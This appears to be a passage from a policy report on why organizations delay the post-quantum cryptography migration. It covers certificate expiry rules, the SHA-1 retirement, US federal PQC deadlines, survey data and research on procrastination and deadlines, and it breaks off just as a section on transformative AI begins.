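Evidence on how companies coped with the first step is thin, partly because its effects came late. A company that renewed on 14 March 2026 could keep its certificate until the middle of April 2027, and the first 200-day certificates did not expire until about the start of October 2026. Before the change, 68 percent of respondents in Entrust's *Digital Trust on a Deadline* (2026) found managing their keys and certificates very or extremely difficult. Sectigo's survey, four months after the first step, found a low level of automation, which suggests that many respondents were not ready for the 100-day limit.

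The people who renew certificates often also have to plan the quantum migration, and Entrust presents the two as competing deadlines for the same teams. Work with a date seems to progress faster. The share of Sectigo's respondents who said they had a complete inventory of public certificates more than doubled in a year, while the share of companies PwC found implementing quantum security measures hardly changed. But Sectigo's two samples differed, and counting public certificates is much easier than replacing a whole company's encryption. A missed renewal also takes a website down on a known day, whereas old encryption keeps working.

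### The retirement of SHA-1

The move away from SHA-1, an older change, shows what happens when browser makers wait to use their power. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Issuers sign a certificate's fingerprint, so an attacker who can make two certificates with the same fingerprint can move the signature from a harmless one to a forged one. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that matching fingerprints were easier to produce than SHA-1's designers had intended, but issuers kept using it in new certificates for about another decade.

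The delay ended when the CA/Browser Forum and browser makers set dates. The Forum barred issuers from signing new website certificates with SHA-1 from January 2016, and the main browsers began to reject the remaining ones during the first half of 2017. Browser makers had announced their plans well before February 2017, when researchers published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The dates therefore did not depend on a demonstrated attack, and no one has yet demonstrated a quantum attack on today's encryption either. E-mail certificates, which web browsers don't check, took longer, and the Forum did not vote to end the last SHA-1 signatures in them until 2026.

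Nick Shevelyov, a former security chief of Silicon Valley Bank, cites the move away from SHA-1 as evidence that banks can manage the quantum migration, according to TechTarget's *As Q-Day looms, 90% of systems are unprepared for PQC*. He says the success of a long transition depends more on governance than on technology. He is probably right, but for public websites much of the governance came from browser makers, whom a bank could not overrule.

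### Deadlines or a few powerful companies

Web traffic moved to post-quantum encryption quickly, probably because one team's work at Cloudflare or Google protected a huge number of connections with almost no extra work for each one. An administrator who upgrades a mail server does all the work to protect that one server, and nobody outside notices. Target dates cannot explain the speed, because Cloudflare enabled the new encryption in 2022, years before it announced a target for finishing its whole migration, and Chrome made the change before Google set its 2029 target.

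Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested the effect of dates more directly by comparing countries. An average of 32 percent of domains used the hybrid in countries with migration targets of 2030 or 2031, compared with 46 percent in countries with later targets. The gap nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for who ran the websites. Among domains on Cloudflare, 93.5 percent used the hybrid in the countries with earlier targets and 94.1 percent in those with later ones. Among domains that owners managed themselves, the shares were 9.6 and 8.4 percent.

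Those results suggest that an early government target is not enough to get website owners moving, but they don't show that deadlines are useless. In March 2026 the earliest targets were still about four years away, and many were only advice to companies. Most Y2K spending came in the last few years before 2000. The scan covered public websites, while government targets tend to prioritize sensitive systems that outsiders can't scan.

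The certificate rule needed both a schedule and browser makers' power to enforce it. Browser makers could make issuers comply, but they couldn't install renewal software on millions of other people's servers, so they had to give the owners time. The schedule let companies budget for the work, and the threat of browser warning pages made the deadlines believable.

Companies already had a reason to automate. CA/Browser Forum rules have long required issuers to cancel some faulty certificates within 24 hours, which implies that customers should be able to replace one in a day. Wilson's ballot acknowledges that practice had not always matched this. A company whose certificates were never faulty could ignore the requirement for years, but it can't ignore an expiry date. Similarly, browser makers could have refused SHA-1 certificates at any time, but little changed until they announced when they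 would.

Browser makers could eventually do the same with key establishment by refusing to connect to any server without a post-quantum method. That would give every public website a deadline for the quantum migration. It would also cut users off from about half of the popular domains in the March 2026 scan, so browser makers have good reason to wait until many more servers support such a method.

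Browser makers cannot refuse a connection between a factory's control system and its pumps, or between a hospital's scanner and its archive. New default settings in shared software will reach devices that receive updates, but not older ones that cannot run the new algorithms. For those older devices, regulators and large customers have the closest thing to a browser maker's power, because they can refuse to approve or buy equipment that still relies on the old encryption.

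## The dates governments and companies have since chosen for the migration

The US government is one of the largest of those customers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography (PQC) by the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures. He also told officials to write a similar date into federal contracts. Other governments and several technology companies have also set dates. Unlike the Y2K deadline of 1 January 2000, these dates can be moved by the people who chose them. Their effect depends on who has to comply, what happens to anyone who is late and whether people expect the dates to hold.

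### Who has set what

Google and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029, according to ITPro's *Quantum threats*. Microsoft said in August 2025 that it planned to finish by 2033, with early adoption from 2029. The dates for US agencies come from Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, which the White House issued on 22 June 2026, and from M-26-15, the memo Vought sent to agencies two days later to carry out the order. On 23 June, the Defense Department published a strategy with its own dates, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO to Release Implementation Plan for PQC Strategy Soon*.

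NIST issued the final version of IR 8547, its schedule for retiring the old algorithms, on 27 October, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Britain's dates come from its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the European Union's come from a roadmap its member states drew up in 2025.

In the table, "priority systems" are high-value assets, high-impact systems, other systems with highly sensitive data, and any that an agency judges particularly vulnerable to a quantum attack. The executive order names only the first two, and Vought added the rest.

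| Set by | Applies to | What must happen, and when | Penalty for missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems | Migration by 2029 | None from outside |
| Microsoft | Its own products and services | Early adoption from 2029, completion by 2033 | None from outside |
| White House, Executive Order 14412 | Federal priority systems | Key establishment by 31 December 2030, signatures by 31 December 2031 | None stated |
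| White House, Executive Order 14412 | "Covered contractors" | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by 31 December 2030 | Depends on a contract rule still to come |
| OMB, M-26-15 | Federal agencies, except national security systems | Migration plan by 22 October 2026, TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, remaining systems by 2035 | None stated |
| Defense Department | Its own systems | High-impact systems by 2030, the whole force by 2031 | None stated |
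| NIST, IR 8547 | Anyone who has to follow NIST's standards | Old algorithms at the user's own risk after 2030, forbidden after 2035 | Breach of the standards |
| NCSC | Organizations in Britain | Inventory and plan by 2028, most urgent migrations by 2031, everything by 2035 | None, because it is guidance |
| European Union | Member states | A start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 | None, because it is a recommendation |

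Vought divides the federal work into five phases. Agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 on inventories and plans, and 2027 and 2028 on pilots and early migrations. They are to migrate key establishment on all priority systems between 2028 and 2030, and signatures on those systems in 2031. All other systems follow by 2035, and agencies may consider how risky each of these is and whether a replacement is on the market. Most of the work on priority systems would therefore come in the last few years before the deadline, as most Y2K spending did.

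Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* explains the two terms in NIST's schedule. After 2030 NIST will "deprecate" the vulnerable algorithms, which means an organization may still use them if it assesses and accepts the risk. After 2035 NIST will "disallow" them, and organizations that have to follow its standards may no longer protect anything with them. The federal requirements don't cover every business, so a company with no government work could still be using RSA in 2040 unless another regulator or a customer objected.

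### How they arrived at these years

The White House gives harvesting, the collection of encrypted data now to decrypt later, as a reason for acting now. Harvesting is also consistent with the order of the two federal deadlines, since signatures only have to be ready before a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists. Vought wrote that progress in the field "may yield a CRQC in the coming decade", but neither document explains how officials got from that estimate to 2030.

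Google moved its target from the 2030s to 2029 after new research in March 2026, according to *How seriously is your business taking the 'Q-Day' threat* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). At the November briefing for congressional staff, Lostri said Google thought the time left was shrinking because theoretical advances in error correction and algorithms could greatly reduce the size of the quantum computer needed, MeriTalk reported.

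Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break current encryption are falling, which is a reason to set an early date, but past migrations were slow enough to suggest that many organizations couldn't meet one. The end of 2030 is a little over six years after NIST published its standards, and NIST estimates that past transitions took 10 to 20 years. The White House therefore set the early date only for priority systems and kept 2035 for the rest. That is 11 years after the standards, at the fast end of NIST's range.

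An organization that completes its migration at the end of 2035 runs a large risk of being late. In the specialists' survey of March 2026, the chance of a CRQC within ten years was 28 to 49 percent. The risk is higher for data that must stay secret for years after the migration.

Google's date is six years earlier than Britain's final one, although both had access to much the same public research. The difference probably has more to do with who must do the work than with the threat. Google writes much of its own software and controls both ends of many of its connections, while a British hospital has to wait for the makers of its scanners and records system to update them. Britain's 2031 deadline for the most urgent work is two years after Google's date and the same as the last American date for priority systems.

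### How a federal date reaches a private company

An executive order binds federal agencies but reaches companies mainly through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. FAR clauses go into contracts with suppliers. Trump gave the council that maintains the FAR 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The council must then take public comments and issue a final rule before the requirement can appear in new contracts. A company that agrees to the clause and misses the date would be in breach of contract and could lose the work.

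By early December 2026 the council did not appear to have published the proposal, but the deadline had not passed. The National Law Review, a legal news site, describes the rule as a first move toward a government-wide compliance regime for contractors. The order does not define "covered", so the rule could apply to every supplier that handles government data or only to a few that run important systems. *Use The New Executive Order As A Canary For Enterprise PQC Migration*, a note from the research firm Forrester, advises contractors to comment on the proposed version, since officials will settle the scope and definitions there.

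Read literally, the wording also sets contractors' deadline for signatures a year before the agencies' own. Agencies have until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, but contractors must comply by the end of 2030 with all applicable NIST standards that include post-quantum algorithms, and two of those three standards are for signatures. Forrester ignores the difference and recommends 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures. The council may also ignore it when it writes the rule.

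Agencies don't have to wait for the FAR before asking vendors for PQC. Vought told them to consult CISA's list of product categories in which post-quantum versions exist, and to require PQC when they buy anything in those categories. He also told them to agree with their cloud providers on who upgrades what. CISA, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, will lead the migration of cloud services that more than one agency uses. A provider that upgrades such a service would often upgrade it for private customers too, much as Cloudflare did for its websites.

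In November GSA asked suppliers which post-quantum products they had or planned, how mature these were and how well they worked with other products, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues RFI on Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness*. Answers were due by 7 December, and GSA did not commit to buying anything. It also reminded suppliers that agencies must use cryptographic products validated by NIST's certification programme. OMB had reported in 2024 that the queue for validation was too long, and Trump's order gives the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, 180 days to speed the programme up. If the queue stays long, suppliers could have the new algorithms ready in 2029 and still be unable to sell them to agencies before the deadline.

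By 19 March 2027, CISA must publish the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a machine-readable list of the cryptography inside a product. These lists could make it easier for customers to see what a supplier has done. An agency that buys a grant-management program, for example, could look up the libraries its scanner misses. Forrester expects buyers to start demanding the lists, because similar lists of software components were rare before a 2021 executive order and then became a common purchasing requirement. It doubts that anyone will produce cryptographic lists for old hardware.

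The other provision is a proposed FAR rule, due by the same date, on how contractors handle outsiders' reports of security flaws. Contractors would have to accept reports of missing encryption and of algorithms that NIST has not approved. The rule might put some pressure on a company that had done nothing to migrate, but probably not soon, because NIST still approves RSA and elliptic curves and doesn't plan to disallow them until after 2035. A researcher who found a contractor using them in 2031 might have no violation to report.

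Companies that don't sell to the government have only indirect reasons to follow the federal dates. Forrester advises them to use 2030 and 2031 as their own benchmarks anyway, because sector regulators, business partners and software suppliers are likely to adopt the same dates. That prediction is plausible, although Forrester also sells help with the migration. Suppliers, at least, have little reason to maintain a separate, weaker product for customers outside government.

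The order sets no deadline for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and hospitals, but it tells the agencies responsible for each sector to help operators write migration plans. Forrester thinks such voluntary advice may later become the baseline that regulators and insurers expect. Voci, of Cloudflare, told the November briefing that operators can add protections around devices that can't be upgraded while they work out how to pay for replacements. Lindsay Fraser of the Blockchain Association, a trade group, said smaller firms without the means to research and test the options would need guidance from the Treasury and NIST.

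### How firm the dates are

Two clauses near the end of the order limit its force. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency without money from Congress has an excuse for being late. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a veteran whose medical file leaked in 2033 could not rely on the missed deadline in a lawsuit. Executive orders routinely contain both clauses, so including them here does not suggest a lack of commitment. But enforcement has to come from inside the government, through the president, OMB's influence over agency budgets, and public criticism from auditors and Congress.

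Money could become an obstacle. If agencies had to complete the work covered by OMB's $7.1 billion estimate in the five years from 2027 to 2031, it would cost about $1.4 billion a year, more than double the yearly average over the original period to 2035. The earlier date may also raise the total cost, because an agency that planned to replace a device in 2034 may have to replace it in 2030.

The new date also makes the list of systems longer. In 2022 Young asked agencies to list other systems whose data would still be sensitive in 2035. Vought wants them to include those whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, and nearly every system that met the 2035 test meets this one too. Even the one agency whose inventory GAO found complete would probably have to add to it.

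Other requirements are loose. Vought asks agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, nearly the same phrase the Biden administration used for 2035. Agencies also decide for themselves which other systems are particularly vulnerable to a quantum attack, so an agency short of staff could shorten its list by judging the risk leniently. Any system left off the list moves to the last phase, where the deadline is several years later.

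So the deadline for the same goal moved five years earlier between one administration and the next. Forrester says deadlines have become steadily more aggressive over 18 months and tells its clients to prepare for further tightening. Sonu Shankar, a senior technology official at the Defense Department, said in November that the department had needed to rethink how quickly its assumptions could change. A manager who expects deadlines only to get earlier has a good reason to start early.

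But a president can also withdraw an executive order or postpone its dates, and a new president will take office in January 2029, before most of the priority systems are due. Congress set some of OMB's deadlines in law, and OMB missed those anyway. Agencies that missed the government's own target for Y2K work still faced a date that nobody could postpone. By contrast, if an agency misses December 2030, the next date it can be sure of is 2035, which officials also chose. A quantum computer that can break today's public-key cryptography might arrive before either date or long after both.

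Corporate dates are even easier to change, because Google needs nobody's permission to move its target and has already done so once. Postponing would mainly hurt a company's reputation. That may matter to Google and Cloudflare, which sell security and have announced their dates publicly, but it would not matter to the many companies that have never announced a date.

The 47-day limit on certificates also has a set date. The CA/Browser Forum could vote to change it, but it is firmer than any of the dates for the quantum migration because browsers enforce the limit automatically. Nobody has built an equivalent check for federal systems. OMB will assess progress largely from agencies' own reports, which have been unreliable on cryptography.

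### What has happened since June

Trump gave OMB 90 days to issue its instructions to agencies, and OMB issued them in two days. Each agency then had 30 days to name someone to lead its migration, the same instruction and deadline that Young had given agencies in November 2022. The Defense Department took longer to provide details, and on 16 November Shankar would say only that the plan for carrying out its June strategy was coming soon. NIST must begin a pilot migration of some of its own systems by 19 December and finish it by the end of 2027.

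Agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October. Neither OMB nor the agencies appear to have said publicly how many did, and outsiders cannot count the plans because they go to OMB by e-mail. Many agencies appear to have been at an early stage still. FedScoop's opinion article *Federal agencies should take these steps before migrating to PQC* cites a Federal News Network report from a week after the deadline, which said that agency security chiefs had formed an informal group to look for gaps and work out how shared tools could find cryptography across the government. An agency at that stage could hardly have written a detailed plan. Vought allowed for this by describing the plans as documents that would mature and by putting the inventory work in the phase that runs to 2027.

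The only evidence on private companies comes from surveys, and none of them allows a sound comparison of the periods before and after the order. DigiCert ran its survey in May 2026, a month before the order, and the other surveys with known dates coincided with the order or came after it.

| Survey | Timing | Earlier figure | Figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, implementing quantum security measures | May to July 2026, before and after the order | 22 percent in 2025 | 21 percent |
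| Axiad, no specific action on harvesting | July 2026, after the order | No comparison | A third |
| Sectigo, full assessment of vulnerable systems | July 2026, after the order | 14 percent in 2025 | 38 percent |

PwC's surveys give the best comparison because they ran in the same months of both years. But some respondents answered before Trump signed the order, and the rest had at most a few weeks to react to it. The order also does not apply to most of the 71 countries surveyed. The unchanged figure shows that companies were not speeding up before the order, but it is almost no help in judging the order's effect.

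In India, which the order does not cover, PwC found 30 percent of companies implementing measures. The share that had neither considered nor planned any fell from 9 percent to 1 percent in a year. According to Voice&Data, this comparison is rough because only 99 people took part, most of them from companies with revenues of $1 billion or more. Still, an American deadline probably did not prompt these companies to act.

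Sectigo found that the share of companies with a completed assessment rose from 14 to 38 percent, though the rise may not be real. Another 44 percent said their assessment was mostly complete, as Woollacott reports, which would leave fewer than one company in five without most of the work done. That is hard to reconcile with PwC's results from the same summer, and Sectigo's two samples differed. Even if the rise is real, it covers a year in which Google also announced its target and certificates began to expire faster, so it may have several causes. Only 4 percent of Sectigo's respondents said their certificate management was fully automated, according to Ivezic, so many would find it hard to act quickly on an assessment.

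Axiad's results suggest that the order may have given some companies a reason to wait. All of its respondents worked for US organizations, and 30 percent said within weeks of the announcement that they were waiting for clearer regulatory guidance. Federal agencies had just received some guidance, but contractors had only been promised a rule whose coverage was not yet defined, and other companies had nothing binding. Axiad did not separate the three groups, so the 30 percent might be mostly contractors waiting to learn whether the rule would cover them, or mostly companies that give the same answer every year.

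ITPro also cites an IBM figure that 69 percent of organizations have no plan for post-quantum cryptography. This is a single measurement, so it can't show a change either.

A scan of websites by Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that earlier national targets made almost no difference, but it ended in March 2026, before the US dates moved. Once the FAR council decides which contractors to cover, researchers will be able to test the new dates more fairly by comparing those companies with similar ones that the rule leaves out.

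## Why work without a deadline gets put off

Nobody can yet compare contractors covered by the new federal rule with those it leaves out, so the cases so far cannot alone show why organizations delay. Economists and psychologists have several explanations, and survey results would look much the same under each. A manager may give too much weight to this year's costs, or may have correctly worked out that waiting is cheaper. The organization may need other companies to move first, or its staff may be fully occupied with work that has a due date. A deadline would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

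### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. Ordinary impatience, by contrast, discounts a cost a little more for each year it is delayed. Because a person with present bias gives that extra weight only to the present, they keep abandoning plans that looked best a year earlier.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) models a person who must do a task exactly once and can choose when. Suppose the task takes 100 units of effort in 2026, each year's delay adds 10, and the person counts any later effort at half its size. In 2026, the 110 units needed in 2027 feel like 55 and the 120 needed in 2028 feel like 60, so the person plans to do the task in 2027. But in 2027 the 110 counts in full, while the 120 needed a year later feels like 60, so the person puts the task off again. The same thing happens every year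 after that, although the effort needed keeps rising.

If a law requires the work by the end of 2029, the person can't put it off for another year once 2029 arrives. They do it then, at a cost of 130. The deadline gets the work done, but not before the final year. US spending on Y2K followed the same pattern, with less than a fifth of it before 1997.

Even a slight bias toward the present can cause endless delay. Suppose a task costs 100 in 2026 and 10 more each year after that. If people count later costs at 90 percent, the 2027 cost of 110 feels like 99, so they put the task off, and they do the same every year. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people "naive" if they don't foresee this and "sophisticated" if they do. A sophisticated person with this slight bias would delay by at most a year, because the 2028 cost of 120 feels like 108. When a task's costs come before its benefits, a small bias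 can severely harm only naive people. Self-knowledge helps much less under a stronger bias. If later costs count at 50 percent, a sophisticated person might accept a ten-year delay, because the 2036 cost of 200 feels like 100.

Some survey answers resemble naive procrastination. For example, some companies planned to spend money on the quantum migration soon but had no roadmap for it. But delay alone is weak evidence of bias, because someone without bias may also wait until the work costs less.

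### When waiting is the right decision

If a company's migration will cost 10 million and the company can earn 8 percent a year on its money elsewhere, starting a year later saves it 0.8 million. If a quantum attack before the migration is finished would cost it 50 million, waiting saves money on average only if the delay adds less than 1.6 percentage points to the chance of that loss, because 1.6 percent of 50 million is 0.8 million. A larger potential loss would lower this limit.

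| Loss from an attack | A year's delay pays if it adds less than |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 percentage points |
| 20 million | 4 percentage points |
| 50 million | 1.6 percentage points |
| 200 million | 0.4 percentage points |

If the migration takes five years, a company that starts in 2026 finishes in 2031, and one that starts in 2027 finishes in 2032. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) that appeared in 2027 would arrive before either had finished, so the delay adds risk only in the year between the two finishing dates. The manager needs to compare the limit with the chance that a CRQC appears in that year, though it is easy to use the chance of an attack next year by mistake.

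The specialists surveyed by Mosca and Piani put the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 28 to 49 percent, an average of 2.8 to 4.9 percentage points a year. Next year's chance must be far lower, because current chips are much too small. The chance for the sixth year is probably much closer to the average. A manager who looks only at the coming year will therefore wait, and will keep waiting until the chance for the coming year passes 1.6 percent. By then the company is about five years late, which looks like procrastination from outside even though the manager has no present bias.

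A fuller calculation changes the limit only slightly. If the company spreads the 10 million over five years, the delay saves about 0.64 million in today's money. A loss of 50 million five years from now is worth about 34 million today. Dividing the saving by the loss gives a limit of 1.9 percentage points.

The best argument for waiting is that even if a CRQC exists, it might never be used against this company, because the machine's first owners would probably save it for valuable targets. If they would choose this company only one time in five, the 2.8 to 4.9 points fall to between 0.6 and 1, and waiting is the better choice. An ordinary manufacturer could reasonably reach that conclusion, but a bank or defence supplier probably could not.

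The migration might also get cheaper as suppliers build the new algorithms into their products. If it cost 5 percent less next year, the delay would save 1.3 million and the limit would rise to 2.6 points. But if the cost rose by more than 8 percent a year, waiting would lose money even with no quantum threat. Gartner predicts a far larger increase, with late starters paying three times as much, though the basis for this prediction is unclear.

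Harvesting adds a cost that begins immediately. Suppose the company could protect its most sensitive connections within a year, well before it finishes the rest of the migration. If it waits, attackers can copy another year's files. Suppose also that those files must stay secret for ten years and that the company would lose 3 million if someone read them. With a 28 percent chance of a CRQC within that time, the expected loss is 0.84 million, which alone is more than the 0.8 million saved by delaying the whole migration. This figure assumes that somebody is copying the traffic, and it would be lower in today's money, but the earlier calculation leaves this loss out because it counts only a one-off attack.

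Rational waiting explains why companies migrate late better than it explains why some have done nothing. An inventory might cost 0.5 million of the 10 million, so putting it off for a year saves 40,000. Without an inventory, the company also cannot find out how long its migration would take or what it stands to lose, so it cannot tell whether waiting is worthwhile. Inventories go out of date, which is a reason not to make one ten years early. But in most surveys about half the companies had not begun at all, and few of them can have worked out whether waiting was worthwhile.

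### Waiting for suppliers and competitors

Some organizations delay because they depend on others. Waiting made sense before NIST published its standards in August 2024, because a company that had installed SIKE, a candidate that researchers broke in 2022, would have had to do the work twice. That reason for waiting has mostly gone, at least for key establishment.

Suppliers also hold back adoption, because a software company has little reason to build post-quantum versions that few customers order, and customers cannot order them until they exist. The US agencies had a similar problem with inventory tools, since some waited for CISA while CISA waited for vendors.

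Competition can delay migration even when there is no technical reason to wait. Suppose the first company in an industry to migrate pays 10 million, and the next pays 8 million because it can copy the first one's methods and hire its consultants. Each company would rather go second, so without a deadline they can all keep waiting, and none gains the experience that would make migration cheaper. A common deadline limits the waiting, as Y2K did in every industry at once. A company that needs five years and must finish by 2035 has to start by 2030, whether or not anyone else has gone first.

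This explanation fits signatures better than key establishment. A website depends on certificate issuers and browsers for signatures, but either end of a connection can upgrade key establishment first, as Cloudflare did. In 2026, waiting for others is therefore a weak excuse for a company that hasn't protected its web connections, though a company waiting for a scanner manufacturer may have a good excuse.

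### Competition from work that has a date

When a security team has more work than it can do, due dates make it easy to choose what to do first. If its certificates expire in March and its inventory of quantum-vulnerable cryptography has no due date, the team should normally renew the certificates first, since it can still do the inventory in April. But new work with due dates arrives in April. As long as such work keeps filling the team's time, the inventory keeps getting put off, even when everyone agrees that it is important.

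People also seem to favour work with a deadline more than the stakes justify. Meng Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee named this the "mere urgency effect". In their experiments, people tended to choose tasks with a short time limit even when tasks with more time offered a better reward. In a company, staff might finish a trivial report due on Friday before work that could prevent a large loss.

The American record fits this explanation well. Federal agencies mostly filed the inventories and cost estimates that had due dates and neglected testing, which had none. The evidence doesn't show whether managers overvalued the urgent work or chose sensibly under pressure. Hiring more people would help if managers chose sensibly, but if they overvalued urgent work, the new staff might also spend their time on tasks with due dates.

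A deadline for the migration would raise its priority, but it would lower the priority of something else, perhaps one of the AI projects that many security leaders now favour. If regulators set a deadline for every important project, teams would again have to choose among them.

### What the experiments on deadlines found

The best-known evidence that deadlines reduce procrastination no longer stands. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported two main experiments. In one, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote three short papers, with either evenly spaced due dates or dates they chose. In the other, 60 students proofread three texts, with 100 errors each, over 21 days. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly found 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those with a single deadline at the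 end.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, concluded that the proofreading data had been tampered with or fabricated. In the group with a single deadline, 18 of the 20 students had a "twin" who found the same number of errors in each of the three texts. Students who did well on one text did hardly better than others on the next. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the same researchers reported that 13 final grades in the other experiment had been changed, 12 of them in favour of the hypothesis.

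*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Wertenbroch, who had asked for the retraction, wrote that he never had access to the data and that "much or all" of them were false. Ariely said that the data could not be trusted and that he was not sure how this had happened.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) had already repeated the proofreading experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*. They gave 124 people three weeks to proofread three texts, paying 20 cents for each error found and deducting $2 for each day a text was late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another could set its own, and a third had only the final date. The deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. An earlier run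 with 120 people, described in a 2024 draft of the paper, gave the same result.

Many participants never finished. In the 2025 run, the group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted the most work, but still only 52 percent of its texts. The same group submitted the least in the 2024 run, and chance could explain both differences. About nine in ten participants who could set their own deadlines did so, which suggests that people want help with procrastination even when the help doesn't work.

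An earlier experiment by the same two economists, Bisin and Hyndman's *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2019), had results less favorable to deadlines. Students were paid to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. A list with any mistake earned nothing until the student corrected it, and the software did not show where the mistake was. Among the 197 students who had two weeks to sort three lists for $15 each, those with only a final deadline completed 47 percent of the lists. Students with evenly spaced deadlines completed 41 percent and those who chose their own completed 37 percent, but only the second drop was statistically significant. In a version with one list and one week, 57 percent finished when they could set their own deadline and 46 percent when they couldn't, but that difference could be chance.

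Bisin and Hyndman think deadlines hurt because many students started just before them, made mistakes and ran out of time. A deadline can commit people to act, but it also keeps them from waiting for a less busy day and hurts those who underestimate the work. The researchers estimate, from personality questions rather than direct measurement, that about 42 percent of the students had a present bias. These students put off a single list but not a series of three, perhaps because repeated tasks prompt people to plan. A company's migration to post-quantum cryptography is more like the single list, while certificate renewals are more like the series.

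Every participant in these experiments had a final deadline, regardless of any intermediate ones. The results therefore help show whether milestones, such as the phases that Vought set for federal agencies on the way to 2035, are useful when there is a final deadline, but they are weak evidence of what happens without one. The results also understate the benefit of finishing early. Hyndman and Bisin found that intermediate deadlines made people finish sooner, which earned the participants nothing extra, whereas an organization that migrates sooner exposes fewer files.

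Other researchers have varied the length of the deadline, and for tasks that benefit the person doing them, more time usually means that fewer people finish. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, gave people café vouchers that expired after three weeks or two months, and cinema vouchers that expired after two weeks or six weeks. In both cases, people were more likely to use the voucher that expired sooner. Present bias does not easily explain this, because it would make people take a treat too early. People may instead assume that they will have more time later.

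Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) review two further experiments of this kind in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Sixty percent returned it when they had five days, 42 percent when they had three weeks, and 25 percent when they had no deadline. Dmitry Taubinsky invited people to complete an online survey, and 59 percent of those given two days did so, compared with 42 percent of those given 21 days. Among people who also got a reminder, the rates were about 74 and 73 percent, so forgetting probably explains most of the gap.

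Knowles and colleagues then ran their own test and got a different result. They wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand, offering to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute online survey. The letters gave one week, one month or no deadline. Responses were lowest with the one-month deadline and highest with none. Almost half of all responses arrived within three days, and only three people in the group without a deadline responded very late, so people without a deadline mostly answered soon or not at all. The one-month deadline seems to have made people feel they could wait, and then they forgot.

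| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | Five days, three weeks or no deadline | 60, 42 and 25 percent |
| Taubinsky | Two days or 21 days | 59 and 42 percent |
| Knowles and colleagues | One week, one month or no deadline | Most with none, fewest with one month |
| Bisin and Hyndman, three lists | Final deadline only, evenly spaced ones added, or self-chosen ones | 47, 41 and 37 percent |
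| Burger and colleagues | 75 hours of study in five weeks, with or without weekly targets | About 40 percent with, over 60 percent without |

Hyndman and Bisin describe the experiment in the last row, by Nicholas Burger and colleagues. It paid students $95 for completing all 75 hours and nothing otherwise, so a student who missed one weekly target lost the full $95.

The New Zealand result is a poor guide to the quantum migration, though it is the main evidence against the idea that a missing deadline causes delay. According to Emily Reynolds of the *BPS Research Digest*, the researchers suggest that charitable appeals already sound urgent because people are used to charities asking them to act now. Anyone who opened the letter could also finish the task in five minutes, whereas a security manager who feels the same urgency about the quantum threat can do no more at that moment than call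 a meeting. A more worrying parallel is between the one-month deadline and 2035. A date that far off may reassure managers that they have time, though nobody has tested this on companies.

### From individuals to organizations

The experiments involved individuals working for days or weeks for small rewards, while a quantum migration takes years and costs a company substantial money. Annual budgets, project managers and auditors help protect companies against an individual's weaknesses, and a regular item on a board's agenda works like Taubinsky's reminder. But somebody has to add that item, and many of Axiad's respondents could not name one person in charge of the migration.

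A company can procrastinate even when no one in it has a present bias. The task that costs 100 now and 110 next year might belong to a manager who has an even chance of moving to another job before then. Someone else may bear next year's cost, so this manager counts the 110 as 55, just as the person with present bias did. The manager's successor has the same reason to wait, so the company's cost rises every year even though each manager weighs their own costs correctly. A deadline would end the delay only if it fell within some manager's expected time in the job, which is a problem for a 2035 target. Reminders would not help much, because the managers have not forgotten the task. They would need to expect blame for the delay itself, for instance from an auditor who checks the inventory every year and publishes the result.

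Evidence from organizations is therefore more useful here than evidence from students, even though nobody assigned the organizations to groups at random. The certificate rule is the closest to an experiment with a final date, but its effect depends on browsers rejecting expired certificates regardless of a manager's incentives. In the student experiments, late proofreaders lost a little money and late word-sorters lost the whole payment, but neither arrangement raised completion. For the migration, a penalty that grows with each month of delay might work better than a single cut-off, because an organization that missed the date would still have a reason to finish. The White House's December 2030 date has neither a growing penalty nor an enforced cut-off.

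## What this implies for preparing for transformative AI

Nobody can say when transformative AI will arrive either. This means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The companies and governments that would need to prepare for it have plenty of other work with due dates. Their slow start on post-quantum cryptography (PQC) therefore gives some idea of how they will respond to AI, although AI differs from encryption in ways that affect what they should do.

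### When forecasters expect it

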